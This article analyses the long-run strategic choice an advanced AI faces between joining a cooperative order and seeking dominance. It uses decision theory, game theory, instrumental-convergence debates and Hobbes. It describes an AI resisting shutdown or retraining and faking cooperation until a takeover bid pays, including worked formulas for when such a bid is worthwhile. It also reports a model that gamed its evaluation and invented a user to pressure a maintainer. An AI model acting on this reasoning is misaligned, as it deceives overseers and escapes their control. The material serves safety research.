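# Long-run strategies of advanced AI: joining a cooperative order or seeking dominance

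## What are the two strategies?

An artificial intelligence (AI) with goals of its own would have to pursue them in a world that already contains people, companies, governments and other AI systems. One strategy is integration, in which the AI pursues its goals by earning the others' trust and keeping the rules of an order it shares with them. The other is dominance, in which it gains enough power that no other agent within reach can stop or punish it. Researchers have studied the choice between them with decision theory, game theory, the economics of predatory rule and the theory of war. The debate also draws on political philosophy, especially on Thomas Hobbes, who held that agreements mean little without a power strong enough to enforce them.

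An AI that chooses integration might run a business that designs industrial catalysts. It rents computing time, pays its suppliers on time and sues a customer who refuses to pay. Inspectors may read its records and examine the machines it runs on. Its makers meant it to care only about catalysts, but it has come to want a complete map of the ocean floor, and it spends its profits on survey ships. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents of this sort as "consumers of law", which use contracts and courts as they cooperate and compete with others.

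An AI can benefit from accepting inspection, since partners turn down deals with an agent they cannot trust. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an AI might therefore make honouring its earlier commitments a final goal, one it values for its own sake, and let others verify the change. Such verification needs equipment. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a sketch of how humans and AI systems could form stable coalitions, Ammann proposes tools including secure hardware and tamper-evident sensors, so that each party can check the other's claims against physical fact.

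The same AI could instead pursue its interest in the ocean floor by seeking dominance. It could copy itself onto computers it does not own, take control of the shipyards and power plants it needs, and build up defences until no government could switch it off. After that, it would keep a contract only when doing so served its interests. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith uses Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for an extreme form of this position, in which the lead in technology and other resources is large enough for complete world domination.

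Dominance in this sense differs from rank among animals or in a schoolyard, because an AI could gain power over everyone without anyone showing it deference. *Three Notions of “Power”* describes the everyday kind of dominance as a simple evolved trick for avoiding damaging fights, one that more capable agents would probably not rely on much.

Most conduct falls between the two strategies. A state may honour its treaties with strong neighbours and bully weak ones, and an AI may keep every contract while it hoards computing power. An agent's current behaviour is also poor evidence of what it will do later. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and treats people well because this yields more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once.

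### Singletons and local dominance

Complete dominance would make an AI a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

Conquest is only one way to form a singleton. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents accept the code and can detect those who break it, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join. If integration goes far enough, it could therefore also end in a singleton, in which many agents with different goals live under common rules.

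Both definitions depend on the words "within reach". Bostrom says a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach of Earth, and that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. An agent has local dominance if it dominates a limited region, such as Earth or the solar system, even if it is weak on a larger scale. An AI that had overcome every human institution might still be a minor newcomer compared with the "cosmic host", the term *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale.

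### Which AI systems face the choice

The question of long-run strategy concerns artificial agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes these roughly as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever ways they believe will best achieve those goals. A program that translates a sentence and then stops has no long-run strategy.

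Carlsmith adds more exact conditions for an AI to seek power in ways its makers did not intend, which he calls "going rogue". The AI must make plans that drive its behaviour. It must understand the world well enough to notice paths to power, and stay consistent enough to finish what it starts. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may have no time to benefit from stolen computers. Integration makes similar demands, because an agent that cannot predict how others will respond to a broken promise has no strategic reason to keep its promises.

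Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a system needs them to run a company or carry out a week-long project. He is less sure that such systems will find going rogue worthwhile. An AI may have an incentive to seek power but a stronger reason not to, depending on how its best rogue option compares with its best lawful one. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears being caught, and how content she is with her present job.

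The choice is most pressing for a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity would choose for it. Such an AI can come into conflict with people without any malice. The catalyst designer, for example, wants maps of the ocean and needs ships to make them, but people want to use those ships for other things.

Bostrom argues that no one can count on a sufficiently intelligent system to see for itself which goals are worth having. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that moral facts might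 motivate anyone who fully grasps them, and replies that an agent could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower thesis that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised mathematical constructions and as physical systems. These claims are about what is possible, and leave open which goals a given training method will produce and how hard it is to produce good ones.

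Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence holds that even if goals can vary so freely, some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with almost any end. Many writers group these means together as power. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea but argues that its predictive use is limited, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. For instance, a fortune in one country and loyal allies in another are useful for different things. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since that serves nearly every goal. Tarsney also discusses two philosophers who are more sceptical. Gallow accepts that some means are useful for most ends but does not count power-seeking among them, and Thorstad argues that the existing mathematical theorems on power-seeking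 fail to prove what their proponents suppose.

How much an agent wants also matters. A goal is resource-satiable if a small share of all resources would almost fully satisfy it. Bostrom thinks human goals are largely of this kind, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. The expected number of galaxies is one in both cases, so an agent that valued each additional galaxy equally would be indifferent. A satiable agent has more reason to accept a modest, secure place in a shared order than to gamble on taking everything. But an agent with modest goals may still keep acquiring resources. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it goes on acquiring resources to check and recheck the count, because nothing else it could do would serve its goal better and it loses nothing by using more resources.

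### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory has a simple model of the temptation to exploit a partner. Suppose the AI has promised a company a catalyst design in exchange for a survey ship, and each must decide whether to deliver before learning what the other has done. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the payoffs below standard. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Company delivers | Company cheats |
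|---|---|---|
| **AI delivers** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **AI cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the company delivers, the AI gets 5 by cheating and 3 by delivering. If the company cheats, the AI gets 1 by cheating and 0 by delivering. Cheating is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning holds for the company. Both therefore cheat and get 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had delivered. The numbers measure how well an outcome serves a player's goals, whatever those are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the problem does not depend on selfishness, because agents who rationally pursue any goals can end up achieving less than if they had not done so.

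Repeating the game lets each player reward cooperation and punish cheating, but this fails in theory if both know which round is the last. Neither has a future to protect in that round, so both cheat. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people tend to cooperate until the last few rounds, which suggests that they are less certain of one another's rationality than the argument assumes.

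Matters change when the players never know that a round is the last. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff next period is worth now; a patient agent's is near 1. The same number can stand for the chance that the relationship continues. Suppose both players follow a strategy that game theorists call GRIM: cooperate until the other cheats, then never cooperate again. Steady cooperation is worth

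3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Cheating now yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values cooperation at 30 and betrayal at 14. A less patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.3, values cooperation at about 4.3 and betrayal at about 5.4, so it betrays.

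A discount factor above 0.5 makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. Two players who expect each other to cheat forever also have no reason to change, and the folk theorem shows that many patterns between these extremes can be stable too. Under GRIM, a single accident ends cooperation for good. A milder rule, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two tit-for-tat players make occasional mistakes, they fall into long runs of retaliation, and their average payoff moves towards that of random play, which is 2.25 with these numbers. A more generous version that forgives a quarter of all betrayals does better. An order that includes AI systems would likewise need some way to distinguish malfunctions from deliberate violations.

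The calculation also assumes that the injured party can always retaliate, which would not hold if the AI became dominant. If one successful betrayal let the AI collect 5 in every round from then on, cheating would be worth 5/(1 − δ). That exceeds the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating at every discount factor, and the gap grows as the AI becomes more patient.

### How people can change the payoffs

Laws can change these payoffs. If a legal system that protects an AI's property raises the value of mutual cooperation from 3 to 4, the minimum discount factor required for cooperation falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If fines instead cut the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner from 5 to 4, the minimum falls to a third. If they cut that payoff below 3, cheating such a partner is worse than cooperating even in a single round. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues for the legal route. She argues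 that control backed by the threat of modification or deletion gives capable systems a reason to deceive, and she proposes a social contract that would benefit both humans and AI systems.

Designing an AI's goals is another way to change this comparison. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and with what consequences. Societies use both against crime when they teach children that theft is wrong and make theft difficult. Some design choices make both strategies less attractive. An AI that cares only about the near future has little reason to pursue a long campaign to gain power, but by the arithmetic above it also has less reason to keep a promise today.

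How much such measures can achieve depends on whether any AI escapes them altogether. Ammann thinks a well-defended coalition could make joining more attractive than attacking, even for systems much more capable than any person. The exception would be a system with a decisive strategic advantage, which she believes would be very hard to obtain in a world with secure computers and well-informed people. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could end up with that kind of power, especially if progress is fast.

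## When does a bid for dominance pay?

A bid for dominance becomes rational for an AI when its chance of success is high enough to justify giving up what it could get by cooperating, even if success is uncertain. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, offers a simple way to calculate how high that chance must be.

Suppose an AI has a single opportunity to bid for dominance. If it cooperates instead, it gets an outcome worth U(cooperate), where U stands for utility, a number that measures how fully an outcome satisfies the AI's goals. If it bids, it either wins and gets U(win) or fails and gets U(fail). When p is the probability of winning, the expected utility of the bid is

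p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(fail).

The bid is the better choice when this sum is greater than U(cooperate). Solving for p gives the threshold, written p*:

p* = (U(cooperate) − U(fail)) / (U(win) − U(fail)).

An AI does better by bidding for dominance if its chance of winning is above p*, and by cooperating if its chance is below p*. If winning is worth no more to the AI than cooperating, p* is at least 1, so no bid is worthwhile.

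### Resource-satiable goals

Imagine that the existing order offers the AI a sure 1% of all resources. A successful bid would bring it everything, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. The threshold then depends on how much the AI values additional resources. If its utility is linear, each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last, and its utility is simply its share of the total. In that case

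p* = (0.01 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.01, or 1%.

This AI would make a bid that had a 2% chance of success, and accept a 98% chance of losing everything.

An AI with a resource-satiable goal behaves very differently. Suppose its utility from a share x is

u(x) = x/(x + 0.001).

This function is 0 when the AI has no resources, one half when it has 0.1% of them, and approaches 1 as the share grows. A 1% share is worth 0.01/0.011, or about 0.909. Owning everything is worth 1/1.001, or about 0.999. The threshold is therefore 0.909/0.999, or about 91%.

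Bostrom's choice between one certain galaxy and a 1% chance of a hundred has the same structure. The certain galaxy is a 1% share, and the gamble is a bid with a 1% chance of success. For the satiable agent, the certain galaxy is worth 0.909 and the gamble about 0.01. Bostrom suggests that it could be technically easier to give a superintelligence a highly satiable goal than to align it fully with what humans want. If so, developers who failed at full alignment might still produce an AI that preferred a modest, safe share to a gamble.

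### What moves the threshold

The share that cooperation offers has a large effect, and its size depends on the AI's utility function. The table varies only the share and keeps the example's other assumptions.

| Sure share from cooperating | p* with linear utility | p* with satiable utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% |

Small concessions to a satiable AI provide most of the available safety. Raising its share of resources from 0.1% to 1% adds 41 percentage points to the chance of success it would need for a bid to be worthwhile. Raising its share from 1% to 10% takes ten times as many resources and adds only 8 points. An AI that values resources linearly requires much larger concessions: to deter it from a bid with an even chance of success, the others would have to give it half of everything.

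The offer also has to be reliable. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that people will shut it down even if it cooperates, leaving it with nothing, the expected value of cooperating halves, and the satiable AI's threshold falls from 91% to about 45%.

Harsher consequences for failure raise the threshold. If failing were as bad for the linear AI as winning everything would be good, U(fail) would be −1 and p* would rise from 1% to 50.5%. It is hard to see how anyone could impose such a penalty on an AI that cares only about resources, though, since deleting it merely brings its share to zero. Lenient consequences are easier to imagine. Suppose a failed bid costs the satiable AI only a tenth of its 1% share. It keeps 0.9%, which is worth 0.900 to it, and the threshold becomes

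p* = (0.909 − 0.900)/(0.999 − 0.900) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

A satiable goal gives much less protection against a bid for dominance when the AI would lose little by failing. If nobody would notice a failed attempt, the AI has nothing to lose by trying, so any chance of success is enough to justify the attempt.

Rivals mainly affect the chance of success. If an AI must overcome several independent opponents and has a 90% chance against each, it has an 81% chance of beating both of two opponents and a 35% chance of beating all ten of ten. At these odds, the satiable AI in the example would not challenge even one opponent, and it would take 44 to deter the linear AI.

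Real opponents are not independent, since they might unite against the AI or it might turn them against one another. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who heads the Alignment Research Center, described the second possibility in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, which Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. He said an AI could recruit human allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut the AI down, people on the street might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing its power.

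Other AI systems can also make cooperation less attractive. If there is a 20% chance that a rival will take over first and leave the satiable AI with nothing, its threshold falls from 91% to 73%.

### Bidding now or later

The formula treats the bid as a choice between now and never. An AI that can wait may hold back even when its chance of success is above the threshold. Suppose the linear AI has a 20% chance of winning today, expects a 50% chance in a year, and faces a 10% risk that its developers will replace or retrain it before then. Waiting gives it a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% chance of winning, so it waits. If it instead expects better security to cut next year's chance to 10%, waiting gives it only a 9% chance, so it does better to act at once.

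More generally, let h be the risk of losing the opportunity in the meantime and δ the discount factor. Leaving aside the small share it gets from cooperating, the AI prefers to wait when

δ × (1 − h) × p(later) > p(now).

An AI that is quickly becoming more capable has a reason to delay its bid and to look cooperative in the meantime. Bostrom's pi calculator fits this pattern. Stronger defences can have the opposite effect in the short run, because an AI that expects them may bid early, while its chances are still poor. An early bid is dangerous, but probably better for everyone else than a later one with good odds.

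This makes an AI's record hard to interpret. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations where going rogue could really succeed "dangerous inputs", and looks for ways to shape an AI's motivations so that it behaves well even there. Developers can safely watch an AI cooperate thousands of times when it has no chance of winning, but both the linear and the satiable AI would cooperate then, so developers can't tell from these observations which of the two they have built.

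### Do most goals favour power?

All of these calculations require some knowledge of what the AI wants, but the instrumental convergence argument is meant to work without it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would all want to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom combined a similar list with his orthogonality thesis and concluded that a superintelligent AI would probably pursue these things whatever its final goal. People might get in its way, and their bodies and property are made of matter it could use. In 2014 Bostrom thought these points outlined an argument that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence, though he hedged most of the individual claims.

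Carlsmith's 2025 version is more conditional because it depends on how an AI's best rogue option compares with its best lawful one. It is therefore close to the threshold formula, since an AI can want power and still judge that a bid for it isn't worth the risk.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom is too quick to infer that something is rational to pursue because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. In the threshold formula, the usefulness of power affects only U(win). Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs are low is already assuming something about the AI's desires.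 This is a fair answer about costs, but it doesn't address the odds, since greater ability raises an AI's chance of success whatever it wants.

#### Gallow's model of random desires

To test the convergence argument, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He gives every possible future a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires, and treats these numbers as random because nobody knows what Sia wants. Every future has the same expected number, and its actual number is equally likely to be above or below that. Knowing how much Sia likes some futures doesn't help predict how much it likes the rest. Sia chooses whichever act has the highest expected utility.

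If Sia has two acts to choose from, random desires are equally likely to favour either, so Sia would be as likely to bid for dominance as to cooperate if there were only one way of doing each. With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, provided the utilities follow a normal distribution. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, and a bid with two equally likely outcomes scores √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The certain act's expected utility varies more from one random set of desires to the next, so among three or more acts it is more often the best option and more often the worst.

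This counts slightly against risky bids but does not rule them out. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one of n acts, which is 25% when there are three. If one of the three were a takeover, most people would find that chance alarming. But real agents have far more options, and the guaranteed minimum shrinks quickly as the number of options grows.

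Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards keeping its present desires when it makes a series of decisions. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose freely between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees it will pick the first prize. Keeping them gives Sia the better of two random outcomes instead of a single random outcome. If all three outcomes follow the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three. An agent like this may resist people who want to switch it off and retrain it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this part of Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

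Sia also tends to make choices that lead to more choices. Gallow describes a game in which a different prize is on offer each day, and taking one ends the game. With ten prizes, the first is Sia's favourite only one time in ten, so Sia usually waits. This bias favours delay when a bid for dominance would be irreversible, but it can also favour taking risks. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because so many possible plans begin with a round of roulette, a Sia with random desires will probably play.

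#### Replies to Gallow

The assumption that an agent's desire for one future is independent of its desire for another can be questioned. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million and one of them almost exactly as much as a world with a million. For such an agent, more resources tend to mean better outcomes. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that his probability distribution over desires was the right thing to object to, and asked which distribution his critics would use instead. That question is hard to answer without knowing how developers will train the AI.

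A further reply is that dominance is valuable precisely because it opens up more choices, which Gallow's own results favour. A small calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose an agent's utility for each future is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If it can choose among k futures, the best one is worth k/(k + 1) on average. Let cooperation leave it nine futures to choose from and dominance ninety-nine others, while failure leaves it stuck with one. The average values are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.5, so for a typical agent

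p* = (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.99 − 0.5) ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

If success were certain, most random agents would choose dominance, because their favourite future would be among the ninety-nine it offers about 92% of the time. Any serious risk of failure removes most of the attraction, because having the nine options available under cooperation is nearly as good as having ninety-nine. If a more restrictive cooperative order left only two futures open, the chance of success needed to make dominance worthwhile would fall to about 34%. The numbers would also change if a few futures were vastly better than the rest, since a wider choice would then be worth more.

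#### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument also relies on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what "promotes" means here. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition needs a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing does not always work as the baseline. If a job applicant will get the post only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes his goal, even though it doesn't make success more likely than the baseline does, because it is the baseline.

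Sharadin concludes that whether an action promotes a goal always depends on which particular action it is compared with. Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but this is not very worrying, because few agents will face only those two options. He notes, as an illustration rather than a policy proposal, that a universal basic income for every agent, human or artificial, would make that situation even rarer. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but he argues that many goals provide no such reason. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

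Defenders of the convergence argument might say that a superintelligence will mostly have goals that need enormous resources. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to expect this, and that defenders who say it give up their original claim, which was supposed to hold whatever the AI wanted.

Even in the gum example, a million dollars would help a little, because the shop might burn down or run out of gum. Extra resources can nearly always make success slightly more likely. Bostrom's example is an AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. But the threshold formula shows how little this may matter. Suppose an AI has an all-or-nothing goal and a 99.9% chance of achieving it by cooperating. If a successful bid for dominance would guarantee the goal and a failed bid would ruin its chances, p* is 99.9%. The AI has a reason to want more power, but the reason is far too weak to justify a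 bid with an ordinary risk of failure.

With a 99.99% chance of success, the satiable AI would seize power to gain less than a tenth of a percentage point. Carlsmith's concern that a superintelligent AI could end up with overwhelming power is most serious because even the satiable AI would bid if it could not realistically lose. A little concern for others could still stop it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an AI to a state that seeks power but doesn't obliterate its competitors, because it gives at least some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. If the AI counted the harm of a takeover as a loss of just 0.01, winning would be worth 0.99 to it and cooperating 0.999, so it would not bid even if it were certain to win.

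### Christiano's warning

Treating an AI's desires as random is a way to represent ignorance about them, but developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary, so much depends on what training actually teaches.

Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He opened his Toronto lectures by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.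 He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain very high even then.

A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within that year at perhaps one in three. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

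These figures are one expert's judgement. They differ from p in the threshold formula because they combine the chances that a sufficiently capable AI will exist, want to take over, try, and succeed. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, a 10% overall risk and a one in three chance of superintelligence imply a risk of about 30% once such a system exists.

In Toronto, Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that training gives an AI an incentive to get a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude model that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it invented another user to argue that the request was reasonable.

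This is good evidence that training can produce goals its designers did not intend. Its relevance to dominance depends on the kind of goal that results. An AI that cares only about its score on the current task would gain little from controlling the world next year. An AI that wants high scores indefinitely has more to gain, because people who catch it cheating will correct its grades, and dominance would let it control the grading. Better grading might make honest work the easiest way to a high score, but it would also reduce what an AI that keeps cheating could expect from cooperating. According to the summary Patel published with the interview, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

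## What does Hobbes's argument say about AI?

Fear can push an agent towards dominance even if it would be content with a modest place in a shared order. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of how this happens among people in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that reasonable people would be at war in a state of nature, where no common power enforces agreements, and that their way out was to submit to a sovereign with the power to enforce them. The argument relies on facts about human beings that may not be true of AI systems.

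### Rough equality

Hobbes begins chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by claiming that people are roughly equal. He grants that some are stronger or cleverer than others, but argues that everyone is vulnerable because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Everyone therefore has a similar hope of getting what he wants, and two people become enemies when they want something they cannot both have.

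Hobbes's argument assumes that no party is safe merely because it is stronger. This is plausibly true of rival AI systems that competing developers build at about the same time. It can also be true of humans and a moderately powerful AI, since the operators could cut its power or retrain it, and it could sabotage systems they depend on.

Hobbes's theory gives an AI no reason to bargain with anyone if it has a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Hobbes considered a being with this much power in chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, to explain God's right to rule. He argued that people set up governments by agreement because none of them could force all the others to obey. A man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion.

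When the gap in strength is smaller, people's opinion of themselves can matter as much as their strength. Hobbes says in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, that even if nature had made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone who wants peace has to acknowledge them as equals. An AI that was superior to people but still needed their cooperation would have the same reason to offer terms they thought fair.

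Copying can make an AI harder to kill than a person, who has one body and has to sleep. An AI with copies in several countries could lose most of them and carry on, provided that it cared about its goal and not about the survival of a particular copy. But identical copies share the same flaws, so an attacker who found one flaw might disable them all, and every copy needs chips and electricity.

### Fear and the first strike

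Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (his word for distrust) makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation, over trifles such as a word or a smile.

Competition is a strong motive for an AI with unlimited wants but a weak one for an AI whose goals can be met with limited resources. Glory probably matters least, since an AI has no obvious reason to mind an insult unless its training produced one. It might still punish a slight to deter others, which Hobbes also mentions. Distrust can arise with far fewer assumptions about an AI's character. Any AI with a long-term goal can be in danger from people who might switch it off, and they can be in danger from it, even if neither wants anything the other has.

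Hobbes thought the most reasonable response to distrust was "anticipation", using force or trickery to master others until no one else is powerful enough to be a threat. Some people conquer more than their safety requires because they enjoy it. Those who would happily stay "within modest bounds" must then expand too, since they could not survive for long by defence alone. A satiable AI could likewise have to expand if it shared the world with a more ambitious one.

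A small calculation shows how much distrust it takes. Suppose an AI cares only about surviving. If it strikes now, it has a 70% chance of surviving. If it waits and its opponent strikes, it has a 30% chance, and if nobody strikes it is certain to survive. Let q be the probability that the opponent will strike. Waiting gives the AI a survival chance of

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.3 = 1 − 0.7q.

If an attacker has a 70% chance of surviving and its victim has a 30% chance, an AI is more likely to survive by striking first than by waiting when the chance that its opponent will attack is above about 43%. If the survival chances are 90% for the attacker and 10% for the victim, that threshold falls to about 11%. The opponent can do the same calculation, and it has more reason to strike if it knows that the AI is frightened.

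Backups can make this situation safer, because the AI has less to fear from an attack, or more dangerous, because others have less power to deter it. If backups raise the AI's chance of surviving an attack from 30% to 60% and change nothing else, the AI does better to wait unless it thinks an attack is at least 75% likely. But backups may also protect it against retaliation. If they also raise its chance of surviving if it strikes first from 70% to 85%, that threshold falls to 37.5%, lower than it was without backups.

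Game theorists use the stag hunt to model conflicts that arise from fear alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters who cooperate catch a stag worth 4 to each. Either can instead hunt a hare alone for a certain 3, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. But each hunter should still go after the hare unless he is at least 75% sure that the other will hunt the stag.

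*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long 2019), a Harvard thesis that applies Hobbes to machine learning, treats the state of nature as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. If humans and a satiable AI would likewise fight only out of distrust, reliable inspection could keep the peace without any threat of punishment. If each would gain by exploiting a trusting partner, as in a prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone would fail, and someone would have to change the payoffs.

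Hobbes defined war as a known readiness to fight that lasts as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary". He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. By this definition, an AI and a government that had never attacked each other could be at war. The harm would come from what they did not do. Hobbes thought that people in a state of war would not farm, build or trade, because they could not be sure of keeping the results.

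Hobbes's own example of kings suggests that life without a common ruler can sometimes be bearable. Kings have no ruler above them, and they keep forts, guns and spies along their borders. But their subjects can work and prosper behind those defences, so war between kings does not bring the misery of war between individuals. Powerful AI systems with secure territory and many copies might resemble kingdoms more than Hobbes's solitary men, and could coexist for a long time without a common ruler.

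### Promises without an enforcer

Agents who fear each other have an obvious reason to make peace. *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, explains why a promise is not enough. If both sides act at the same moment, neither has to trust the other, but often one must go first. Hobbes says that in the state of nature, whoever goes first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people also fear punishment.

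The philosopher David Hume later described the same problem with two farmers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer who receives help today has no selfish reason to return it. His neighbour expects this, so he doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. The catalyst designer would be in the neighbour's position if it had to send its design before the company handed over the survey ship.

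Hobbes knew of only two motives that could make people keep their word, fear and pride in not needing to break it, and he thought such pride too rare to rely on. An AI might be more reliable if, as Bostrom suggested, it made honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change.

In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes doubts that alliances are enough to protect people. A few extra fighters can decide a contest between small groups, which tempts the stronger group to invade. In a large group, members who each act on their own judgement hinder one another, and a small number of people who agree can defeat them. Even if the allies win under a single commander, they fall out once they no longer have a common enemy.

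Hobbes contrasts people with bees and ants, which live together without a government because what is good for each of them is also good for the group. Copies of an AI that all have the same goal could be more like the bees. They could form a large alliance without promises or a ruler, while their human opponents would need both. This would be a serious advantage even if no single copy were more intelligent than a person. They would lose this advantage if each copy cared about something of its own, such as its own score or survival, because they would then be rivals.

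### Sovereignty by agreement and by conquest

People can set up a sovereign by agreement. Each person promises the others that he will give up his right to govern himself to one person or assembly, provided they do the same. The sovereign can then use their combined strength to keep order. Hobbes thinks this force is necessary because "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

Long tried a version of this with simple AI agents that learned by trial and error in the Civilization Game, which he designed to resemble the state of nature. Standard learning agents often fail to cooperate in such games when cheating brings a quick reward. Long let his agents take account of how their opponents were learning and vote by majority for a sovereign, which then altered their rewards. The agents then learned to cooperate. The experiment supports Hobbes's claim that enforcement can make cooperation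 worthwhile for selfish learners. It has limited bearing on very powerful AI, because one of the Hobbesian premises Long applies to AI is rough equality, and a sovereign can't discipline an agent that is able to resist it. It also leaves open whether several powerful AIs would create a ruler for themselves.

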